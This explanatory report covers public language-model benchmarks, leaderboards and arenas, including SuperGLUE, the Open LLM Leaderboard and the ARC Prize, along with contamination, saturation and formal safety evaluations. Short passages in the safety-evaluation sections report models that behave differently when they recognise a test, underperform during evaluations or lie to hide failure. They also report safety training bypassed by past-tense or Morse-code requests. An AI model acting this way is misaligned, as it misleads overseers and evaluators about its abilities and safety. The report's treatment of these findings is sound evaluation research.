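# Public benchmarks and crowd-voted arenas as quality checks on language models

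## What benchmarks, arenas and safety evaluations are

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and writes replies to what people type; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Public testing of these models takes two main forms. Researchers write shared tests and post each model's score, or a website lets anyone ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. No single authority runs public testing, but developers quote the results when they release a model, buyers and journalists use them to tell good models from bad, and some people hold that public testing can serve as a seal of quality. Developers and governments also run separate tests, mostly out of public view, to find out whether a model could cause serious harm.

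### Benchmarks, leaderboards and arenas

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school maths word problems, and a model earns a point when its answer exactly matches the correct one. The test set is the part of a benchmark used for scoring. A researcher with 5,000 word problems might publish 4,000 for practice and keep 1,000 as the test set. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score, such as the one for SuperGLUE, a 2019 benchmark of language understanding.

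Researchers were comparing systems in public before today's models existed. In a shared task, organisers give every team the same problem and data, then score all the entries by one rule. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) names two early examples: the TREC competitions, in which teams built systems to search the same collection of documents, and the WMT shared tasks, in which systems translated the same passages.

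An arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. Someone might ask for a firm but polite letter to a landlord, read two drafts and pick the second. Each comparison is called a battle. On the largest arena, voters can choose A, B, a tie or "both are bad" (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Who Defines "Best"?*). A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. That arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. Singh and colleagues say it rose quickly because multiple-choice exams no longer resembled the open-ended things people wanted from a chatbot, while an arena receives new questions every day. However, an arena has no answer key, and a voter may prefer the more confident of two letters to a landlord without noticing that it misstates the law.

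Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system behave badly in order to find its faults. For example, a tester might ask for bomb-making instructions in Morse code to see whether the model refuses, as it would in plain English. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint statement by AI researchers, reports that one recent system consistently answered such requests, and that people discovered this only after its release. A benchmark puts the same fixed questions to every model, whereas red teamers change their approach as they learn what the system lets through. This makes red teaming better at finding unexpected faults, but its results are harder to compare across models. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that the result depends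 on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and what tools the model can use.

### What quality assurance asks of a product

Quality assurance is the work of checking that a product is fit to sell. For an electric kettle, this means checking that it boils water and that it switches itself off when it runs dry instead of catching fire. These are separate checks, since a kettle that boils water very quickly can still start a fire. Whether the checking protects anyone depends on who does it, including whether they work for the manufacturer, and on whether somebody keeps a kettle that fails out of the shops or recalls it.

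Mature safety-critical industries often set a numerical limit on how frequently a system may fail. But according to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists do not yet have a robust, quantifiable way to assure anyone that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

Public testing of models deals mainly with the first of the kettle questions, and many people share the work. University groups and companies write benchmarks without asking permission. Developers choose which of them to run and which scores to publish. Strangers supply the questions and votes in an arena. Participation is therefore more decentralised than rule-setting. Jung and colleagues observe that a small group of creators designs and finalises most evaluations, while a far larger and more varied audience uses the results. An arena's operators likewise decide how often each model appears and when to retire it.

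The computer science researchers in *The Trust Paradox* (2026) distrusted leaderboards but still used them as "weak priors", a rough first filter when there were too many models to try. That seems a reasonable way to choose three models for a trial run, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a model is safe to release. Also, nobody who contributes to a leaderboard has a duty to act when a model does badly.

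### Formal safety evaluation

In industry, "evals" usually means benchmark tests, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), while in discussions of AI safety the word may also cover red teaming and studies with human subjects. In this report, a formal safety evaluation means planned testing for specified serious harms. The developer or an outside evaluator with special access to the model does the testing, and the results bear on whether and how the developer releases the model.

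Safety evaluations test what harm a model could enable. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes tests that look for the upper limit of a dangerous ability. Evaluators run these tests before the developer adds safety guardrails, and they may use extra training, carefully worded prompts and additional software to draw out the model's full abilities. A related method, the uplift study, measures how much the model adds to what people could do without it. One group of volunteers works through steps of a laboratory protocol with the model's help, while a second group has only web search. The difference between the groups' results is used to estimate the added risk.

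Evaluators can seldom test the harm itself. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind gives the example of biological weapons. Evaluators cannot observe whether an amateur builds one, but they can check whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. The value of this check depends largely on how closely the test resembles laboratory work. The developer compares the result with a threshold, the level of ability at which severe harm becomes possible, and leaves a margin below it because the tests cannot run constantly.

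Safety evaluations also test how a model tends to behave. Bengio and colleagues distinguish capabilities (what a model can do) from propensities (how it usually acts). Two models that can write equally convincing lies would get the same score on a test of persuasive writing, even if one hardly ever lies and the other lies whenever the truth would mean admitting that it had failed at a task. Propensities are hard to measure because a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently than it does with real users. Experimenters have also seen models perform below their true ability during evaluations.

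Safety evaluations also test how well a model's safeguards hold. A safeguard is a protective measure, such as training a model to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes. Evaluators try to get past the safeguards of the finished system, and the Frontier Model Forum advises repeating the test whenever the developer changes the safeguards or gives the model a new tool. Small changes in wording can be enough to get past safety training, and researchers have done so by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

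Safety evaluations do not prove that a model is safe. An evaluator can show that a model is capable of something dangerous by getting it to do it, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model is incapable. The 2025 Singapore statement acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges that most risk evaluations lean towards underestimating the worst case. The results still influence decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

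### Four ways a score can mislead

Suppose that a benchmark called "Medical Judgement" consists of multiple-choice questions whose correct option is usually the longest. A model that always picks the longest option scores 80 per cent without any medical judgement. This benchmark lacks construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the thing the benchmark names. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps behind such a claim. Benchmark designers start from a phenomenon such as reasoning, choose a task to represent it and a metric to score the task, and then make a claim about the phenomenon, and any of these steps can go wrong. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school maths, for instance, but are more doubtful when people read its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

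A team of 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles presenting them offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The sample excluded benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Benchmarks can miss a drop in reliability, as in an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe. Researchers gave language models further training to make them sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models.

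Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen without anyone cheating. For example, a developer's software might collect a public web page containing a 100-question geography quiz, along with millions of other pages. The model might then score 95 on the quiz but 70 on 100 new questions of the same difficulty. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the problem to an exam on which two students both score 92 per cent, one by reasoning and one with the answer key, so nobody can tell them apart by their marks alone.

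Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping test questions secret closes only one of five routes to contamination. The model may still have trained on the case reports from which an expert wrote the questions, or on news of an event it is supposed to predict. It may have learned the pattern of a puzzle so well that new numbers make no difference. If it can use tools, it may also look up the answers during the test, so each test run needs its own check. This last route stretches the usual meaning of contamination, which concerns training data.

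A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates the best models. If five models score 97, 97, 98, 98 and 98 on a spelling test, a buyer cannot tell from the scores which one spells best. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects that appeared in 2020 and was meant to be hard. GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent on it then, against roughly 90 per cent for human experts.

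Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure this effect in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, a measure of how far chance alone would move it. They then use this ratio, R, to calculate a saturation index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top scores become impossible to tell apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation, with an index of at least 0.7.

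That count depends on a choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, instead of the number itself, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate. On a test of 400 questions where the best model scores 92 per cent and the fifth-best 90, their index is 0.95, which is very high saturation. Using the full 400 in the formula would give 0.38, which is moderate. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changes between the two versions, so comparisons between benchmarks depend less on this choice than the count does. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test set secret made no visible difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks did this. If a test was valid, saturation may simply mean that models have mastered the task.

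The economist Charles Goodhart observed in monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. For example, suppose arena voters favour answers with headings because careful answers often have them. If a developer trains its model to put headings on everything, the model gets more votes without its answers becoming more careful, and headings are no longer a sign of care.

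No test question has leaked in this example, so a search for contamination would find nothing wrong. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists selective reporting and tuning to raters' preferences, along with training on test items, as ways a score comes to measure the effort to raise it. This can also happen unintentionally. Bean and colleagues note that when many teams compete on one benchmark for years, the techniques they develop end up suited to that specific benchmark.

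### Five questions for any public test

Anyone who wants to know how much a particular test can assure can put the same five questions to it.

1. What does it measure? The name of a test is a poor guide, and it helps to read some of the tasks.
2. Who judges the answers? It may be an answer key, a member of the public, a paid expert or another model. Voters notice rudeness at once, but few of them can tell whether a drug dose is right.
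3. Who can distort the result? Developers can train on the questions, voters can vote in bad faith, and operators can show one model more often than another.
4. Which serious harms could it reveal, and how early? A test that starts on the day of release cannot keep a dangerous model from being released. If the developer has let people download the model, it cannot be recalled afterwards either.
5. What happens after a bad result? On a leaderboard the model moves down the table. In a formal safety evaluation a bad result may lead to more safeguards, a delay or a narrower release, but often the developer makes that decision itself, and Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism by which anyone else can check, before release, the developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

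## SuperGLUE: a shared test with a public scoreboard

SuperGLUE is a benchmark of eight English reading tasks that researchers from New York University, Facebook, the University of Washington and DeepMind launched in May 2019. Anyone could run a system on the tasks, upload its answers and get a place on a public leaderboard, which also showed a score for humans. At launch the best system was nearly 20 points below the human score, but by early January 2021 two systems had passed it.

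### Why GLUE lasted only a year

SuperGLUE replaced GLUE, which largely the same group had released in April 2018. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing datasets of sentences and sentence pairs. One task was to tell whether a sentence is grammatical, and another was to tell whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Most systems at the time could do only the task they were built for. GLUE scored each system by its average over the nine tasks, which favoured methods that worked on many of them.

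The most successful methods first trained a model on a large amount of ordinary text (pretraining), then trained it further on examples of one particular task (fine-tuning). Google's BERT, from 2018, is the best-known model of this kind. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that the top GLUE score rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 on 24 May 2019. Nangia and Bowman also paid crowdworkers to take the test and got a human score of 87.1. By early July, the best system had scored 88.4.

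GLUE was now close to saturation, but its tasks did not cover everything that is difficult in English. GLUE also included a separate diagnostic set of sentence pairs that test specific points of grammar, logic and common sense, such as "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the best models scored 0.42 on this set and humans scored 0.80. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, therefore kept the diagnostic set and GLUE's two hardest tasks, and looked for harder tasks to replace the rest.

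### The eight tasks

The researchers invited proposals and received about 30. They wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do without specialist knowledge and that a computer could mark. They tested the candidates on BERT and on crowdworkers, and dropped those on which BERT beat the crowdworkers or came close. On one rejected dataset, BERT scored 91.9 per cent and the crowdworkers 84. This was a sensible way to build a test with room for improvement, but the 20-point gap at launch was partly a result of this selection, so it didn't measure how far machines were behind people at reading in general.

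The table shows the eight tasks. The scores for BERT and humans come from Wang and colleagues, and those for DeBERTa come from a copy of the leaderboard in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021). DeBERTa is a Microsoft model that took first place in January 2021. Where a task has two measures, the table gives their average.

| Task | What the system must do | Test items | BERT, 2019 | DeBERTa, 2021 | Humans |
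|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia passage | 3,245 | 77.4 | 90.4 | 89.0 |
| CB | Judge how far a writer or speaker is committed to a claim | 250 | 79.7 | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect of an event | 500 | 70.6 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| MultiRC | Mark several proposed answers about a paragraph true or false | 1,800 | 47.0 | 76.0 | 66.9 |
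| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name, using a news article | 10,000 | 71.7 | 94.3 | 91.5 |
| RTE | Judge whether one text implies another | 3,000 | 71.6 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same sense in two contexts | 1,400 | 69.5 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| WSC | Judge whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 146 | 64.3 | 95.9 | 100.0 |
| Average | | | 69.0 | 90.3 | 89.8 |

In one COPA item, the system reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and must choose whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. A WiC item pairs "Room and board" with a sentence about a man nailing boards across windows, and the system must recognize that "board" has a different sense in each. In a WSC item, Mark tells Pete lies about himself and Pete puts them in his book. The next sentence is "He should have been more truthful", and the system must work out that "he" is not Pete.

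MultiRC is harder to score well on. In one paragraph, a girl called Susan invites five friends to her birthday party. One is ill, but on the day all five turn up. The question is whether the sick friend recovered, and the system must judge each of several answers, including "Yes" and "Yes, she was at Susan's party". One of the task's two measures gives credit for individual answers, while the other, exact match, gives credit for a question only if the system judges every answer to it correctly. Humans scored 81.8 on the first and 51.9 on exact match.

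### Scoring, rules and diagnostic sets

Each task makes up one eighth of the total score, because Wang and colleagues knew of no fair way to weight them. Since the tasks differ greatly in size, one WSC question is worth almost 0.09 points of the total, nearly 70 times as much as one ReCoRD question.

Researchers could download the test questions but not the answers, so they uploaded their system's predictions to a server that marked them. Each user could submit at most twice a day and six times a month. Without a limit, a team could have altered a few predictions at a time and kept whatever raised the score, until it had in effect worked out the answer key. The rules also barred teams from using the test questions in any way while developing a system. This was harder to enforce than the submission limit, because the organisers could hardly check what a team did on its own computers.

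Alongside its eight tasks, SuperGLUE has two diagnostic sets that do not count toward the overall score. One is the set of sentence pairs from GLUE. The other, Winogender, tests for gender bias with pairs of items that are identical except for one pronoun. A pair might describe an engineer who tells a client that "he" or "she" will finish the drawings, and the system has to judge whether this means the engineer will finish them. The gender parity score is the percentage of pairs for which the system gives the same answer both times.

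A system that gives the same answer to everything gets a perfect parity score, so the score is only informative alongside accuracy. BERT scored 97.8 on parity but was right only 51.7 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Wang and colleagues treat a poor result as clear evidence of bias but warn that a good one does not show that a model is unbiased. The set also leaves out the pronoun "they" and every kind of social bias other than gender.

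### The scores from 2019 to 2022

A program that always gives the most common answer scores 47.1 on SuperGLUE. BERT scored 69.0, and 71.5 with extra training on related datasets. *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021) recounts that less than three months later, Facebook's RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, reached 84.6. Google's T5 scored 88.9 in October 2019, and a later version scored 89.3. T5 was already far ahead of humans on MultiRC and ReCoRD, and for that reason *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced T5, suggests that the scoring of these two tasks may favour machines.

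OpenAI's GPT-3 scored only 71.8 in 2020, but without any fine-tuning. Its input included 32 examples of each task, whereas the higher-scoring systems had been trained on up to 100,000.

Google's T5 + Meena scored 90.2 on 5 January 2021 and Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 a day later, according to Endicott's *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*. The DeBERTa entry was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. In its announcement, Microsoft gives 89.9 for a single model, 0.1 above the human score, but concedes that DeBERTa is "by no means" at the human level of language understanding, because people can take on a new task with little or no demonstration.

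Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had reached 90.6 by 3 July 2021, a date given in *ERNIE 3.0* (2021). *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) records that on 8 October 2022 a model called Vega v2 led with 91.3 and humans were eighth. The top of the table had become crowded. Vega v2 was 0.1 points ahead of the next system, ST-MoE-32B. Its WSC scores imply that it got three more of the 146 questions right, which was worth about 0.26 points, more than its entire lead.

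### What passing the human baseline showed

The systems had surpassed humans on average, but *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) pointed out that this did not mean they had done so on every task. DeBERTa trailed humans on five of the eight tasks. Its average was higher because it led by 9.1 points on MultiRC, one of the two tasks whose scoring T5's developers had questioned. Without MultiRC, humans would have led by 93.1 to 92.3.

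Shavrina and Malykh blame the arithmetic mean. They recalculated the leaderboard using geometric and harmonic means, which penalise a very low score more heavily, and humans came first. However, they also included the two diagnostic sets, which the official total leaves out. With these, humans come first on the arithmetic mean too, by about 89.4 to 88.3. On the eight scored tasks alone, DeBERTa leads on all three means, and by more on the geometric and harmonic means because they penalise the humans' lowest score, on MultiRC, more heavily. The choice of tasks therefore affected this ranking more than the kind of average did.

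The human score is also less reliable than it looks. Wang and colleagues took the figures for four tasks from earlier papers. For the other four, they hired crowdworkers, had them practise on up to 30 examples, and kept those who did at least as well as the median. Five of these workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. They answered all of WSC, but only 100 questions from each of the other three tasks. On BoolQ, a score of 89 on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, more than twice DeBERTa's lead on that task.

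Conditions also varied between tasks. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) found that pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD to $23.75 on the tasks that SuperGLUE's creators ran themselves, and that nobody had stated the pay for MultiRC. Most tasks used a majority vote, which corrects one person's slips, but WiC averaged individual scores.

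Nangia and Bowman had already shown with GLUE how much such choices matter. Their crowdworkers scored 66.4 at judging whether sentences are grammatical, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. The crowdworkers did much worse than BERT at spotting equivalent Quora questions, but they had seen 20 examples and BERT had trained on 364,000. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT on only 500 examples per task, its GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 68.5. Some of the models' advantage probably came from far more practice with each dataset's labeling conventions.

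Some of the official answers are wrong or arbitrary. Declerck and colleagues found a BoolQ item whose official answer is that it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, even though the passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. A MultiRC item accepts "Mass of the object" as a cause of changes in motion but rejects "The object's mass". A careful reader loses points on such items, but a system may get them right if the training data contain similar quirks.

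#### Shortcuts and annotation artefacts

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he did not see a face. Shortcut learning is similar: a model learns a cue that happens to accompany the right answer instead of the skill being tested. The cue is often an annotation artefact, a pattern accidentally left by the people who wrote or labelled the test items.

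Tasks like RTE, in which a system judges whether a first text implies a second, are a well-studied case. For several such datasets, crowdworkers had to write sentences that contradicted a given one, and many just added a negation. A model could then do surprisingly well by reading only the second sentence. Declerck and colleagues review this work, along with studies in which BERT came close to human accuracy on the original test but fell to chance or below on new items where the usual cues suggested the wrong answer.

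Most of that evidence comes from datasets outside SuperGLUE, but *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) examined COPA, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, and found that some words occur more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. BERT used these cues. When the researchers added items to cancel them out and trained BERT on the balanced set, it did about as well as before. RoBERTa did not seem to depend on the cues at all. So a shortcut in the data does not prove that a model has learned nothing else.

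Scores rose most steeply on WSC, from chance to 89 per cent within months. In *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) suspected that much of this rise came from how teams set up the task. A system can judge whether "he" is Pete, or it can compare Pete with Mark and choose the likelier. In the paper's experiments, presenting the task as multiple choice added 2 to 6 points. SuperGLUE's rules let each team choose its set-up, so a difference between two scores on the same task could reflect the set-up as well as the model.

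WSC's sentences are meant to require common sense, so that a system cannot solve them just from which words tend to occur together. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) notes that scoring the answers is easy, but checking that the sentences meet this condition is hard, partly because the result depends on which texts one uses to count how often words occur together.

#### Evidence of real progress

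The diagnostic set of sentence pairs gives some reason to think that much of the progress was real. Doing well on it didn't improve a team's place on the leaderboard, so few people had a reason to game it. The set also seems free of the artefact described above. In 2018 Wang and colleagues trained two simple classifiers to guess the label from the second sentence alone, and on this set they were right 32.7 and 36.4 per cent of the time, about as often as random guessing among three labels. On a scale of 100, BERT scored 23.0 in 2019. By 2022 Google's PaLM scored 72.9, still below the human score of 76.6.

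The exception is Vega v2, the system at the top of the leaderboard, which scored −0.4 on this set and a perfect 100 for gender parity. The SuperGLUE paper reports the same two scores for a crude baseline that ignores word order. The team may have uploaded placeholder answers, which would not have hurt its ranking. Declerck and colleagues find machines ahead of humans on six of ten tasks, but one of the six is gender parity, where the machines' lead depends on Vega v2's 100.

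### What researchers gained

Before GLUE and SuperGLUE, a developer could report results on whichever datasets suited the system. A shared test with withheld answers made results from different laboratories roughly comparable. The data were free to download, and SuperGLUE's creators released software that reproduces their baselines, so a university group could check a claim or enter its own system. Vega v2, with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), finished above PaLM, which has 540 billion. Without a common test, Zhong and colleagues would have found it much harder to argue that performance depends on more than size.

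The shared benchmark also drew effort from many of the leading laboratories, and scores rose from 69.0 to 90.3 in less than two years. But laboratories could appear on the leaderboard without fully explaining their methods. When T5 + Meena passed the human score, Google had not yet explained what it had changed, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*.

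### What SuperGLUE never tested

In nearly every task, the system chooses from a short list of answers. Wang and colleagues wanted tasks that a computer could mark reliably, which ruled out much of text generation because automatic scores for generated text often differ from human judgements. They also left out medical notes and other specialist texts. A system could therefore top the leaderboard without being able to write a letter, summarise a report or hold a conversation.

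A model could also score low on SuperGLUE and still become popular. Declerck and colleagues collected early results for ChatGPT, which answered the questions without fine-tuning. It scored 58.0 on COPA, where guessing gives 50, and 64.6 on WiC, and it was below the human score on all five tasks for which they give results. Anyone who chose a chatbot by its SuperGLUE score would have passed over ChatGPT, which millions of people were starting to use. Arenas test something much closer to how those people used it.

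Apart from Winogender, SuperGLUE does not measure harm. No item tests whether a system gives dangerous advice or helps someone write a convincing fraud, or how it responds to a user in distress. VentureBeat noted in 2021 that language models were picking up prejudices from the web, such as placing "Islam" near words like "terrorism", and that most language benchmarks failed to capture this. SuperGLUE was never offered as a safety test, and most of the systems on it were research models that did not answer the public directly.

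### SuperGLUE today

Samuel Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's creators, told VentureBeat in January 2021 that there was no reason to expect the benchmark to detect progress beyond a small remaining margin, and that no successor was coming soon. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark records, lists SuperGLUE as effectively retired since late 2022. Later contests with hidden tests have replaced it for ranking new models.

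The tasks remain useful for comparisons with older or smaller models. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024), for example, used them to test whether a model of BERT's type can learn from examples in its input, as GPT-3 does. A DeBERTa model with about 1.5 billion parameters averaged 68.4. This was close to the result OpenAI had reported on the same tasks four years earlier for the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

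## The Open LLM Leaderboard and the ARC Prize: open entry and hidden tests

SuperGLUE's organisers let researchers download the test questions but kept the answers private. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran from 2023 to 2025, was more open than SuperGLUE and used tests whose questions and answers were almost all public. The ARC Prize, a yearly competition since 2024, is more restrictive and decides its winners on tasks that only a small group of people has seen.

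### How the Open LLM Leaderboard worked

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. In 2023 one of its teams tried to reproduce the published scores of several models and found it nearly impossible, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. Developers published scores without the code that produced them, and often chose prompts and settings that suited their own model. So the team began running the tests itself, giving every model the same questions in the same order. It used one fixed version of the Harness, free testing software from the research group EleutherAI.

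Anyone could submit an open model, meaning one whose parameters people can download. Submissions waited in a queue for spare time on Hugging Face's research computers, and a hobbyist's model got the same treatment as one from Meta. The leaderboard had scored more than 7,500 models by the time its tests changed in 2024, and Hugging Face puts the final total at over 11,000.

Open entry also filled the leaderboard with models that few people used. Some of the highest-ranked models were experiments that had gone through more than 20 rounds of fine-tuning and merging (combining the parameters of several models into one). In 2024 Hugging Face added a hand-picked list of notable models and let users vote on which submissions to test first.

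### The new tests of 2024

By then the leading models had reached human level on several of the original tests, including MMLU, and outside researchers had found wrong answers in MMLU. The software that ran the maths test GSM8K also wrongly treated a colon as the end of an answer, so a reply that began with "Let's work through this:" could be cut off there. Several models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, had scored zero on GSM8K for this reason and later did well on harder maths.

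Hugging Face replaced all the tests with six harder ones. MMLU-Pro offers ten options per question instead of MMLU's four. GPQA contains science questions written by PhD-level specialists, and MuSR includes murder mysteries about 1,000 words long. The other three cover competition maths, following exact instructions such as "include keyword x", and 23 difficult tasks of various kinds.

Hugging Face also changed how it averaged the scores. Guessing scores about 50 per cent on a test with two options per question, so it rescaled each test to make guessing worth 0 and a perfect score 100. Suppose model A scores 0 on a written test and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. Their plain averages are 26 and 25, which puts A ahead. After rescaling, A's 52 becomes 4, and B's 40 becomes 0 because it is below chance. The averages are then 2 and 5, which puts B ahead.

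### How contamination happens and how people detect it

Hugging Face had also seen signs of contamination. Some popular collections of fine-tuning data included GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A volunteer might fine-tune a model on a ready-made collection of half a million questions and answers without knowing that a few thousand of them come from a benchmark. If someone else merges that model with two more, the new model may also score too high on that benchmark, and the person who submits it may know nothing about the original data.

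The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. Only someone who has the data can do this, and most developers keep theirs private. A search for exact wording also misses translated or rephrased questions.

Outsiders can compare a model's scores on related tests instead. Hugging Face plotted GSM8K scores against scores on the new maths test and found that some models did well on GSM8K but scored almost zero on the new one. This gap is suspicious but proves little, because the new questions were much harder and required answers in a strict format.

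Researchers can get better evidence of contamination by writing new questions that match the old ones in topic, format and difficulty, then giving a model both sets. Suppose it scores 85 per cent on the old test and 75 per cent on 200 new questions. The standard error of the second score is about 3 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The new questions might still be slightly harder. Researchers can check this by testing models that finished training before the old test came out and so cannot have seen it. If those models score 4 points lower on the new questions, contamination could explain about 6 points of the first model's 10-point drop.

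### The end of the leaderboard and what replaced it

In March 2025 burtenshaw announced the leaderboard's retirement on Hugging Face's site and recommended Chatbot Arena as the "first port of call" for finding the best model. The problems behind the 2024 overhaul probably contributed to the retirement, since most of the new questions were also public and likely to become less useful as tests in the same way.

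Hugging Face now lets any user submit a benchmark score for any model, according to its *Community Evals* (2026). A benchmark's creators publish a file that specifies how to run it, and the benchmark's page displays the scores in a leaderboard, with badges for results that can be reproduced. A model's developers can hide results they dislike, but the site keeps a record of who changed what and when, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). Hugging Face admits that these measures will not stop developers from training on test sets.

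Other organisations were already using secret tests. *Challenging Human-Level Models* mentions Vals.AI, which wrote its own tests for finance and law, and Scale AI, which ranked models on unpublished questions in languages, maths and coding.

### How the ARC Prize keeps its tasks hidden

The AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, in 2024. Its ARC-AGI benchmarks (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) test how well a system solves unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change such as filling every closed outline with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two members of the public with no special training.

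ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026 and consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to work out what the buttons do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with the median person who completed the level, so a model that finishes every level but wastes actions scores less than 100 per cent.

ARC Prize divides each benchmark into three sets. Anyone can download the public tasks and practise on them. The semi-private set is for testing commercial models, which run on their developers' computers, so ARC Prize has to send the tasks to the companies it is testing. The companies promise not to keep the data, but ARC Prize accepts that some tasks may leak over time and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores, because a shrinking gap can be a sign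 that semi-private tasks have leaked.

Scores on the private set decide the competition, which takes place on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. Entries run without internet access, which stops them from sending the tasks to anyone but also rules out commercial models such as ChatGPT. Under the 2025 rules, entrants saw their semi-private scores during the contest, and ARC Prize scored their work on the private set only once, after the contest closed. This prevents the trial and error on hidden tests that SuperGLUE's organisers tried to reduce by limiting the number of submissions.

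The limits on computing power are tight. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that had twelve hours on four modest graphics processors for ARC-AGI-2 and nine hours on a single larger one for ARC-AGI-3. To fit these limits, the system used a heavily compressed version of a free Chinese model with 176 billion parameters. It reached 87.22 and 75.56 per cent on the contest's public leaderboards.

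ARC Prize winners must publish their code. The Decoder put the prize money on offer in 2026 at $2 million. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85 per cent target on ARC-AGI-2 and shared a $150,000 bonus, while the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 went unclaimed.

### Public and hidden scores compared

Since the public and hidden tasks are of the same kind, comparing them works much like the fresh-question method. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives these scores for ARC-AGI-1, in per cent:

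| System | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's entry | 42 | 43 |
| icecuber, a winner from 2020 | 39 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 | 21 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8 | 4.5 |

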